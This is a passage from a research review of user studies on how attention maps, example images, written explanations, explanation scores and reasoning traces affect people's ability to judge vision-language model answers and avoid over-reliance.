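The software made two edits to each photograph, removing one region with high attention and one with low attention. Ideally, the first edit removed something the answer should depend on and the second removed something irrelevant. The user could then check whether the model reacted sensibly to both.

Human attention is a good basis for this because Das and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that someone would need to see to answer the question. For "Is the lamp on?", such a map would presumably highlight the lamp. The error-map study found that the transformer's own attention often differs from human attention, so the software might remove some wall beside the lamp as the "high attention" region. If the answer stays the same, the user sees two edits that make no difference and may conclude that the model is reliable.

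Removing the brightest region of the software's attention map may not remove what the model's answer depended on. The software averaged attention in the last layer, much like the standard map in the error-map study, and this leaves out most of the model's attention. A map that showed which regions the answer depended on could still be useful even if people disagreed with it, because removing those regions would reveal odd ways the model reaches its answers.

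*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) presents a newer method, which selects the visual concepts to edit from a VLM's written explanation instead of its attention. The method changes these concepts in the image, for example by replacing seagulls with pigeons, and tests the model again on the same question. If the explanation relied on the seagulls but the new answer does not reflect the change, the explanation was probably not faithful.

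### Similar photographs as examples

Experiments with image classifiers, which label images instead of answering questions about them, also suggest that the choice of examples matters. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to accept or reject a classifier's labels. All of them saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw either a heatmap or three similar training photographs with the same label.

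| Display in addition to the label | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and a map of the most prominent object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Users did about as well with the map of the most prominent object as with Grad-CAM, even though the map came from a separate program and didn't reflect the classifier's reasoning. On the general images, they did significantly better with similar photographs than with either of these. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with similar photographs than with confidence alone. A wrong label can look convincing beside three photographs of a similar breed, especially to someone who can't tell the breeds apart.

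*PCNN* (2023) addressed this problem by showing photographs from several of the classifier's most probable classes, not just the top one. In a study with 60 users, this reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy by almost 10 points compared with showing examples from the top class only. Users need to see examples from the other likely classes to notice that one of them fits better.

Heatmaps have done better in some experiments. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted an image classifier's output significantly more accurately when they saw heatmaps, but were still right only 60.7% of the time.

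### Comparing several answers from current models

When a current VLM answers the same question several times, disagreement between its answers may be a sign of an error. Such a sign is especially useful to blind people, who can't check an answer against the image. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested this with 15 blind or low-vision users. For each of nine difficult images, the researchers collected three descriptions from each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims.

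Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims when they had a single description, 2.24 when they had a list of all nine, and 2.62 when they had a merged description with a summary of agreements and disagreements. Between the single and merged descriptions, the number of actual errors they identified rose from 7 to 63 and the number of false alarms from 5 to 13, so most of the additional flags were correct.

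Nine descriptions also contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find, and the study doesn't establish that they caught a larger share. Nearly all the statements they flagged were ones they noticed through inconsistencies, which can make a correct statement look wrong or leave a shared error unnoticed. One participant distrusted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. If all three models had made the same error, participants would have seen agreement.

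Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that people gave too much weight to agreement between a model's verdicts on images and text. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical details. Half of them also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

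When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Normalised accuracy therefore fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. The researchers had deliberately made disagreement uninformative in this experiment, so it may be a better warning in practice. Participants also never found out whether the advice was right, so they could not learn how far to trust agreement.

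Users can't detect a consistent error by comparing repeated answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, studied this problem with questions about charts. Suppose a model always reads a bar as 5 units too high. It reads a bar of 10 as 15, and redrawing the chart in different colours doesn't change its answer. But if the bar's value doubles to 20, the model reads 25, although doubling its first answer would give 30. This mismatch reveals the error even when no one knows the correct value.

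Khanbayov and Kurban tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 chart questions and found 97 wrong answers that stayed largely the same when only the chart's style changed. Editing the data in ways that should change the answer flagged 54% of these errors, but also 14% of correct answers. Such edits can therefore reveal errors that repeating the question with a restyled chart misses. The test didn't involve users. The method also requires the data behind the chart, and software has no equivalent data for an ordinary photograph.

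### The case for examples and its limits

Users can interpret examples without knowing how the model works, which gives examples an advantage over internal states. This advantage also fits the 2018 result that instant feedback helped people far more than displays did, since feedback consists of examples. Seeing failures may be particularly important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied heavily on language models from the first trial, and feedback about failures was necessary to reduce that reliance.

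*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of images, each made up of an original and an edited version with a different number of things to count, such as an animal's legs. A small Qwen model was right on 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. It gave the same answer after the edit for 131 of those 138 images. A user who saw only normal animals would think the model could count legs, but seeing one edited example would suggest that it was repeating the usual number.

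However, examples take time to read. In the five-photograph version of the guessing game, each question produced 25 related answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 13 of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process. Merging the descriptions made comparison easier, but some participants still found the merged version overwhelming.

Editing images has become cheap, but the results are not always usable, and a bad edit could make a good model look unreliable. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits out of 5,079 attempts, for about 643 yuan in total, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit. The edits took about 17 hours with two running at a time, or roughly 24 seconds per attempt, which is a long wait for someone who has asked a simple question. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training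 Priors* (2026) accepted only 110 of 302 candidate images for its counting task, because it is hard to generate images with one unambiguous correct answer.

A more serious problem is that examples can miss rare failures. If a type of failure affects 2% of questions, two random examples have only a 4% chance of including it. Fifty examples have a 64% chance, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%. An internal state is available for every answer, including the one the user is asking about, so a good internal signal could warn of a failure that no example had covered.

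Choosing examples deliberately would reduce this problem if failures follow patterns. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that leading VLMs fail in a few recurring ways, which a smaller model can learn to predict from the image and question alone. Software could use these predictions to show users the most relevant past mistakes. The paper also finds that different models largely share these types of failure, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than if their errors were independent.

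## Experiments on what users think the model can do

Users also form an opinion of the whole model, which affects what they ask it. Someone who knows that a model counts badly can count the oranges in an image themselves instead of judging its answer. Two studies measured these opinions. In one, people who saw attention maps ranked a model's abilities more accurately, although the study was too small to establish by how much. In the other, people who read a model's written explanations rated all its abilities higher, including one that the researchers had secretly removed.

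### Ranking four types of question

In their 2020 study of competency prediction, Alipour and colleagues asked people to rank four types of question by how well a VQA model handled them. The questions were about actions, attributes (such as colour), objects and counts. They tested the older grid model and the small transformer whose maps look smoother. For each model, ten people saw attention maps and another ten did not.

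Each participant came in person and worked through 100 questions in 25 blocks. Each block had one question of each of the four types, in random order. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and its confidence. Participants in the map groups saw the attention map and rated how helpful it was before they saw the answers. At the end of each block, all participants ranked the four types.

| | Older model | Transformer |
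|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actions | 81.21% | 88.35% |
| Accuracy on attributes | 70.83% | 86.63% |
| Accuracy on objects | 64.46% | 71.84% |
| Accuracy on counts | 45.78% | 60.14% |
| Final correlation without maps | 0.757 | 0.611 |
| Final correlation with maps | 0.805 | 0.921 |
| p value for the effect of maps | 0.07 | 0.000000037 |

The correlation compares participants' rankings with the model's true ranking, which is the same for both models. For four items without ties, the rank correlation formula becomes

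ρ = 1 − Σdᵢ² / 10

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of type i. A participant who gets everything right except for swapping objects and attributes has two differences of 1 and scores 0.8. There are only 24 ways to order four items, and four of them score 0.8 or more, so a random guess does that well one time in six.

A participant can score well while knowing very little about the model. Someone who knows only that it is worst at counting, and orders the other three types at random, averages 0.6. Someone who also knows that it is best at actions averages 0.9. The transformer's final correlations, 0.611 and 0.921, are close to these figures, so the maps may have taught people just one more fact about the model.

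That fact would also be hard to learn from the answers. The transformer's accuracy on actions is less than 2 points higher than on attributes, and participants saw only 25 questions of each type. Even someone who kept a perfect tally of right and wrong answers would often rank those two types in the wrong order, and would average a correlation of only about 0.8 for either model. Both groups with the older model came close to that correlation, so the maps could have raised it only slightly.

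The transformer group that saw maps scored higher than a perfect tally would. The maps may have contained information that the answers did not, but prior expectations or luck could also have contributed. The score may also depend on how the correlation was calculated. The paper doesn't specify whether it used each person's ranking or the group's average ranking. Averaging would cancel out some individual mistakes and give a higher figure.

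### What ten people per group can show

If one participant in a group of ten swaps two neighbouring types, the group's average correlation changes by 0.02. The difference of 0.048 for the older model is therefore equivalent to two or three such swaps.

The difference for the transformer is much larger, but its p value is implausibly small for a comparison of two groups of ten people. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 people into two such groups, so even if everyone with maps had outscored everyone without them, a test based on reshuffling the participants would give a p value of about 0.00001, roughly 300 times the reported one. Alipour and colleagues used a t-test, which can give smaller values, but only if the scores within each group are almost identical. More probably, they counted each block or ranking as a separate observation, which exaggerates the certainty, as counting thousands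 of predictions from 90 people did.

About half of the transformer's gain also depends on its comparison group's low score. People without maps scored 0.611 for the transformer and 0.757 for the older model, although they saw the same kinds of information and had to find the same order. If they had scored 0.757 for both models, the gain from the transformer's maps would be 0.16 instead of 0.31.

The maps may have helped people learn faster. Alipour and colleagues fitted a learning curve to each group's correlation c after b blocks:

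c = αe^(−βb) + δ

Here δ is the level at which learning stops, and α and β determine how far and how fast the group improves before reaching it. For the older model, the steepest rise was 0.0769 per block with maps and 0.0105 without. At those rates, people with maps would correct one swap of neighbouring types after about 10 questions, and people without them after about 76. For the transformer, the rates were 0.0468 with maps and 0.0253 without. Faster learning would matter because few users study 100 answers before they start relying on a model. But these slopes come from curves fitted to ten people per group, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

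The helpfulness ratings suggest how maps could show users which type of question a model is worst at. Participants rated 17% of the older model's maps for counting questions unhelpful, compared with 8% for action questions. For the transformer, the figures were 7% and 3%. Both models were worst at counting, and participants rated their counting maps unhelpful about twice as often as their action maps. How helpful a map looks is a much weaker guide to whether a single answer is right, since the transformer got about 40% of counting questions wrong but participants rated only 7% of its counting maps unhelpful.

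Smoother maps may simply make a model look more competent, as Alipour (2022) notes in *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, a dissertation that reprints the study. To limit this effect, the study showed each participant only one model. A good overall impression of the model could easily raise a participant's rating, but it would not improve their ranking of four types.

### Taking away a model's colour vision

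In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used ratings to test whether participants would notice that VQA models lacked colour information, and whether written explanations would help them notice. They secretly gave the models some images in greyscale, as if a camera's colour sensor had broken, while showing participants the same images in colour.

The study used three models that generate an explanation along with each answer. Half the images were photographs from the VQA-X dataset. The other half were computer-generated scenes from CLEVR-X, which show simple objects that differ in size, colour, material and shape.

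The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly when given the image in colour but incorrectly when given it in greyscale, so they could attribute every error to the missing colour. But because all the greyscale items had wrong answers and all the colour items had right ones, participants who rated the greyscale items lower might have noticed only that the answers were wrong.

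In Experiment A, 80 people saw only the answers. In Experiment X, another 80 saw the same answers with the models' explanations. Each person judged 32 of the 128 items. For each item, they said whether the answer was correct and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI recognises colours, shapes and materials, understands the scene, and is competent overall.

Sieker and colleagues expected participants without explanations to rate every ability similarly low after a wrong answer, because they could not tell which one had failed. Participants with explanations should have been able to identify colour as the ability that had failed. The researchers therefore expected explanations to raise the rating for overall competence, by showing which abilities still worked, but not the rating for colour.

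### Higher ratings for every ability

The table gives the average ratings for greyscale items, combining the results for the different models and datasets.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

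Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour. For NLX-GPT, one of the three models, the average colour rating on photographs rose from 1.73 to 2.36. All the increases were statistically significant. The tests treat each person's 16 greyscale ratings as independent, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Even if the correlation between one person's ratings were as high as 0.3, the p value for colour would still be about 0.001.

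The higher colour rating was clearly an error, because the models had lost colour information. The increase in the shape rating from 2.18 to 2.77 may have made it more accurate, since the models still had shape information and participants who saw only answers rated shape recognition 4.44 on average when the same models received colour images.

The explanations did not make people accept more wrong answers. Participants correctly judged 88% of the greyscale answers to be wrong without explanations and 90% with them, which is unsurprising because they could check each answer against the colour image. They also noticed that the explanations didn't fit the images, giving them a median rating of 1 out of 5 for consistency with the image, compared with 4 for fluency. People seem to have thought better of a model that wrote fluently, even when they could see that both its answer and its explanation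 were wrong, though the model's average ratings all stayed below the midpoint of 3.

In Sieker and colleagues' experiment, the average competence rating for correct answers was significantly lower with explanations (4.29) than without them (4.48). Most of the difference came from one model, PJ-X, whose explanations participants found less convincing. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explanations raise perceived competence whether or not the answer is correct.

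The gap between people's impressions of the model after right answers and after wrong ones was 2.77 points without explanations and 2.25 with them, so explanations made those impressions a slightly poorer guide to when the model can be trusted.

Automatic evaluation would not have revealed the problem. BERTScore, which measures how similar a generated text is to a reference text, gave NLX-GPT's explanations of photographs 0.72 with both colour and greyscale images, while participants' ratings of the model fell from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

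### How a model can name a colour it never saw

In one example, NLX-GPT is asked "What season is it?" about a photograph. Given the colour image, it correctly answers "summer" and mentions green grass. Given the greyscale image, it answers "fall" and adds "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It is right that the trees are green, even though it received no colour information.

This can happen because each word depends on the words before it as well as on the image. For example, "green" is likely to follow "the trees are" whatever the image looks like. In the computer-generated scenes, the question often contains the colour. The model mentions a yellow cylinder when explaining its wrong answer to a question about whether there are more "large yellow shiny objects" than metal things. Sieker and colleagues had hoped that explanations would contain wrong colours or none, which could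 have alerted participants to the defect, but the model's correct guesses hid it.

A model can also infer the colour from its own representation of the object. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained probes to read the typical colours of 708 kinds of object from the hidden vectors of vision encoders. They used greyscale images and evened out the brightness so that a probe could not just learn that yellow things look pale. For the largest encoder they tested, the probe identified the typical colour of 48% of objects it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

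To check that the greyscale images kept no trace of the original colour, they repeated the test with recoloured objects. After these images were converted to greyscale, probes could recover the object's typical colour but not its altered colour. The colour information must therefore have come from what the object was.

Displays of internal states can also mislead users about what the model sees. A probe or a word label might show "green" for a tree in a greyscale photograph, and a user would naturally conclude that the model had seen green. A better test of whether the model sees colour would be an object in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry. A model that calls it red is probably relying on what strawberries usually look like.

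Newer models still name colours that aren't there. Chen and colleagues asked three vision-language models for the colour of the object in greyscale images, and the models answered "gray" only 15% to 23% of the time. Some of the other answers are understandable, because the question could mean the object's real colour.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer question, "What color is the [object] in the image?", with black-and-white line drawings. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour for 15% to 25% of uncoloured drawings of objects with a typical colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did. None of the models invented colours for abstract shapes.

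Nemitz and colleagues also asked the models to state a rule for how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. In one case, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and still called it red. Its answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with strong colour associations. A careful reader could catch this contradiction, but nothing in the "green trees" explanation shows that colour is missing.

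Models also underestimate how often losing a whole input changes their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), ten VLMs answered questions with either the image or the text missing and predicted whether their answers would change if the missing input were restored. The answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model and condition. None of these newer studies repeats Sieker and colleagues' experiment with people, but they suggest that the cause of the problem remains.

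### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If a display raises someone's rating of every ability by half a point, their ranking of those abilities stays the same, so Alipour and colleagues would have recorded no harm, while Sieker and colleagues would have recorded inflated ratings. Alipour and colleagues didn't ask people how good they thought the model was overall, so their attention maps could have both improved people's rankings and inflated their opinions of the model.

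Sieker and colleagues' ratings also indicate how well people identified colour as the weakest ability. Even without explanations, participants rated colour lower than the average of the other three abilities, which the researchers had not expected. Explanations widened this gap from 0.33 to 0.65 points in the computer-generated scenes. In photographs, the gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.09, though changes this small may be due to chance. Explanations may have helped people identify the defect in the computer-generated scenes while inflating the colour rating in both datasets. A likely reason for the difference is that 59 of the 64 questions about computer-generated scenes included a colour word, compared with 3 of the 64 about photographs.

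The displays also differed. A written explanation gives reasons for the answer, while an attention map only marks regions of the image. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the effect of one-sided arguments with science and mathematics problems that participants couldn't solve themselves. Participants rejected about 47% of wrong answers with no explanation, 42% with an argument for the answer, and 53% with arguments for and against it. With 25 people per condition, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the pattern in Sieker and colleagues' ratings. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) also report that longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

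Participants also had very different opportunities to learn. Alipour and colleagues showed each person 100 answers from one model, along with its confidence. Sieker and colleagues showed each person 32 answers from a mixture of models, some given colour images and others greyscale ones. They mixed the items so that participants wouldn't get used to one pattern, but as a result "the AI" could see colour in one item and not in the next. Someone who used a single colour-blind model for a week might well notice the defect from its answers alone.

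Sieker and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of defect and a few models, partly because they couldn't get others to run. They also removed colour only after training. A model trained on greyscale images from the start might make errors that are harder for users to recognise.

*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied speech translation rather than visual question answering. Users with fluent or intermediate knowledge of the source language got better at understanding the system's errors as they used it, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Transcripts of the speech helped people form an accurate mental model, whereas highlighting likely errors in the translation encouraged over-reliance. A transcript lets users who know the language check an intermediate step for themselves. With highlighted errors, users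 may assume that everything unmarked is correct.

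## User studies with current vision-language models

Most participants in the experiments so far saw displays that researchers had built. Users of today's assistants usually see only text: an answer, some supporting detail and, with some models, a reasoning trace. Recent user studies have therefore mostly tested whether people can judge answers from what the model writes. Written explanations alone are a poor guide because they make both right and wrong answers more convincing. People judged answers better when software first checked the explanation and gave them a score for it.

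### What users of today's assistants see

Apps for blind and low-vision people show how these assistants work in daily life. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 people for two weeks as they used an app modelled on two mainstream apps, Be My AI and Seeing AI. The user takes a photograph, gets a description and can then ask GPT-4o questions about it. In *Say It My Way* (2026), eleven blind people used Be My AI itself, which the paper also treats as a conversational form of VQA.

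Such apps show users text but not the model's internal states. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that language models rarely give an answer alone and add supporting details by default. Developers who want to show probabilities might be unable to. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier display that told blind users in words how likely a description was to be wrong, but it needed confidence scores that closed models don't provide.

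Participants in the diary study rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Its descriptions were very accurate, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. When the question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained at least one invented detail, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Someone who trusts the app because of its good descriptions could easily trust its wrong answers too. The average rating doesn't show whether participants trusted the wrong answers less than the right ones. All of the participants were experienced users of such apps.

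Blind users check answers by retaking photographs, comparing apps, using their other senses or asking a sighted person. But errors remain hard to detect without sight, according to earlier research that *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) summarises. The blind participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment rated reliability at 5.78 out of 7 when they had only a single description, and at 3.93 when they could compare several. They flagged only 24 claims in single descriptions, 13 of them because details were missing. Missing detail is a weak sign of error, since a model can easily invent details.

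### Scoring an explanation

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a score could help people who can't see the image. In one example, the model has to choose whether a photograph shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn, and it wrongly chooses noon. Its explanation is that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak and that there is a clock on the building, but it doesn't include the time on the clock.

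The first score, visual fidelity, measures how much of the explanation matches the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions about visible details, such as whether the building has a clock, and then answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers:

visual fidelity = number of details confirmed / number of details checked

The example scores 0.50, so GPT-4o confirmed only half of the details.

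The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The software first hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. It then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon". Another model estimates the probability P that the remaining text supports each statement, and the software calculates

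contrastiveness = P(model's answer) / sum of P over all possible answers

In the example, the text supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness is the probability for "noon" divided by the sum of all three, 0.98 / 1.71, or about 0.57. Multiplying this by the other score gives a combined score of 0.29. An explanation has to do well on both scores to get a high combined score.

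The user sees the combined score as a percentage labelled "AI Confidence that the explanation is correct". Both scores it combines come from separate models that assess the written explanation, and neither uses attention weights, hidden vectors or probabilities from the model that gave the answer. The label could therefore mislead people into thinking that the percentage is the answering model's own confidence.

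### How much the scores helped

The main experiment used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset that requires everyday knowledge as well as the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered half of them correctly. Thirty participants used each version of the display and judged ten answers each, giving 300 judgments per version. They saw the question, the answer and the explanation but not the image, and could say they were unsure.

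| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 60.7% | 14.0% | 59.1% |
| Explanation and a random score | 50.7% | 18.0% | 59.9% |
| Explanation and visual fidelity | 58.7% | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Explanation and contrastiveness | 56.7% | 8.7% | 64.1% |
| Explanation and both scores | 48.7% | 11.3% | 66.4% |
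| Explanation and the combined score | 45.3% | 8.7% | 70.2% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points (19% in relative terms) and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points (25%). If one person's judgments are as weakly correlated as in the earlier design-effect example, the margin of error on the accuracy gain is about 9 points. The true gain could be small, particularly because the combined score produced the highest accuracy of the dozen displays that He and colleagues compared with the explanation alone.

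Random scores also reduced over-reliance, by 10 points, perhaps because a low number beside an answer makes people doubt it, whatever the number means. The difference between the combined and random scores was only 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the experiment doesn't establish that the combined score prevents over-reliance better. There is stronger evidence that the combined score helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It made people reject fewer right answers, while random scores made them reject more and left accuracy almost unchanged.

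The combined score helped people judge both right and wrong answers, whereas the error maps of Ray and colleagues made people worse at recognising right ones. The score should therefore remain useful with a model that is usually right, as long as it still separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

On VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, participants saw only the visual fidelity score. Their accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 55.3% to 44.7%. This test had no random score for comparison, so some of this reduction may again come from showing any number.

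Describing visual fidelity in words worked better than showing it as a number. The display listed up to two details that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it had not. Accuracy with this display was 69.1% on VizWiz and 68.6% on A-OKVQA. Unlike a percentage, the list shows users which details of an explanation to doubt. For contrastiveness, accuracy was slightly lower with words (61.3%) than with a number (64.1%).

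He and colleagues recruited American native English speakers with university degrees and did not seek out blind participants. Hiding the image reproduces only part of a blind user's situation, because a blind person who took the photograph may know which room they are in or what they are holding, and has experience of the mistakes visual question answering apps make.

### A second opinion from a stronger model

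GPT-4o answers 91% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly, compared with 70% for LLaVA. When GPT-4o checks LLaVA's explanations, users benefit from a better model's view of the image. Simply showing GPT-4o's answer beside LLaVA's might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

The scores are less informative when no stronger model is available. For LLaVA on A-OKVQA, the average visual fidelity was 0.181 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations, the difference was 0.085. A model that misreads a sign may misread it again during the check. Contrastiveness remained more informative, with a difference of 0.248 for GPT-4o, perhaps because it tests for missing evidence in the text and doesn't require the model to read the image again.

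On VizWiz, GPT-4o's combined scores were higher for answers marked wrong than for those marked right. Much of the problem was how the answers were marked. One of the researchers' experts examined 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong but had high visual fidelity, and judged 12 of them valid. In one case, GPT-4o had answered "downtown Toronto" where the official answers were phrases like "tall buildings".

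The experiment also did not show participants an obvious internal state, LLaVA's own answer probability. On A-OKVQA, this probability was a better estimate of how often LLaVA was right than the combined score was, though not on a harder set of questions.

### Explanations make people decide, but not always correctly

He and colleagues ran another version in which participants judged each answer first by itself, then with the explanation and finally with a score. Across the seven A-OKVQA groups, participants were unsure about 71% of answers at first and 24% after reading the explanation. But they were right in about 59% of the cases they decided before reading it and 61% of those they decided afterwards. Reading the explanations led participants to decide on many more answers, with hardly any improvement in the accuracy of those decisions.

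The scores also helped less in this version, raising accuracy to about 63%, though none of these groups saw the combined score. Participants had already given their judgment twice before they saw a score, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with text-only questions. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, whose answers were right half the time. The researchers had ChatGPT write one explanation supporting the right answer to each question and another supporting the wrong answer. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

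Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One of Theta's explanations, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

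Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers; when there was no explanation, it fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. But a private photograph usually has no source to link to. A blind user can notice when an explanation contradicts itself but not when it contradicts the image, and a fluent but false explanation may not contradict itself. Sieker and colleagues' greyscale study suggests that seeing the image doesn't fully protect people from being misled by fluent explanations either.

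### Corrections that the reasoning leaves out

A reasoning trace could be more useful than an explanation, because the model writes it before answering. If the model misread the image and then corrected itself, the trace could show the user where the difficulty was. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested how ten openly available VLMs handle such errors. They planted one false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue with the image still available.

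The results cover only questions that a model answered correctly without the false statement. For photographs of everyday scenes, the models still reached the right answer in 49.8% of cases and adopted the false one in 46.0%. With a harmless opening sentence, accuracy was 94.3%, so the false content caused most of the errors. When a written description replaced the image, the models reached the right answer 86% of the time despite the false statement, which suggests that they are much worse at checking their reasoning against an image than against text.

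Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 traces and agreed on 89.5% of them. Traces that ended in the false answer almost never included any mention of a conflict with the image. When a model reached the right answer, more than half of its traces contained the correct fact but no acknowledgement of the false statement. Gemma 4 recovered most often, but less than a third of its recoveries included a mention of the conflict. A user therefore can't conclude from a trace without corrections that the model made no mistakes along the way.

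Sometimes the trace and the answer disagree. In 2,914 traces, the reasoning settled on the false answer, but in 742 of these the model then gave the right one. In only 22 traces did the reasoning settle on the right answer and the model give the false one. So when the reasoning and the final answer disagreed in this way, the final answer was right in 97% of cases. A user who treated the contradiction as a warning, as Kim and colleagues' participants did, would usually have rejected a right answer. This figure may not apply to errors that arise naturally, because Lyu and colleagues planted the false statements and used only questions the models could already answer.

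The wording of a trace can also falsely reassure readers. Adding "Looking at the image" to the planted statement made models less likely to recover, though a reader would probably take the phrase as a sign that the model had checked the image. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate fell from 61.1% to 43.8% across all three types of task.

An attention map wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. Models that adopted the false statement still attended to the image, usually almost as much as when they recovered. Lyu and colleagues measured attention to the object in question in two models. Even when the answer was false, the object received 1.5 times as much attention for its size as the rest of the image in one model and 3.9 times as much in the other. The study shows that many of these traces contain little evidence of error, but it didn't include human readers, so it doesn't show how people interpret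 them.

### What prospective users asked for

Few researchers have asked users what they would want to see. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with eight people at a university in Berlin in December 2024. Five were students of software engineering or digital design, two were design professors and one was a researcher. None had significant experience with VLMs.

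The participants first worked in pairs on questions about short videos. One partner was blindfolded and had to answer from a description that the other read aloud. The pair then compared these answers with those of GPT-4o, which received only the same description, and Video-LLaMA, a small VLM that received the video. The blindfolded players and GPT-4o were both right 75% of the time. Video-LLaMA did much worse, inventing objects and sometimes describing the video without answering the question. The participants came to distrust it and suggested dropping it from the game. They found GPT-4o's answers more believable, even when those answers were wrong.

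The participants then reviewed designs for a web app for studying trust. They wanted to use a model before rating their trust in it, and preferred choosing from a few categories to using a continuous slider. They considered a scene graph of the video as important as the written answer. They asked to zoom in on the graph, move its parts and mark individual objects or relations as wrong, which would let users correct one detail without rejecting the rest. But a scene graph that a VLM generates is another of its outputs, and can be just as wrong as a written answer.

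A workshop this small can find problems with a design and suggest features to test, but it can't establish how common a preference is. Chiatti and colleagues report that 71% wanted the text and graph on one page, which probably means five out of seven people. Even if these seven were a random sample of users, the true share could be from 29% to 96%. The participants were also design and software specialists commenting on features that the researchers had proposed, and nobody tested whether a graph would help them spot errors. Chiatti and colleagues present the workshop as exploratory, and in their longer survey, *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025), they also treat their findings as preliminary requirements for future studies.

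### Heatmaps for doctors

Few studies appear to have shown people heatmaps from current VLMs. One of the few close cases is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with advice from a VLM. The model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. This task is narrower than VQA because nobody asked the model a question in words.

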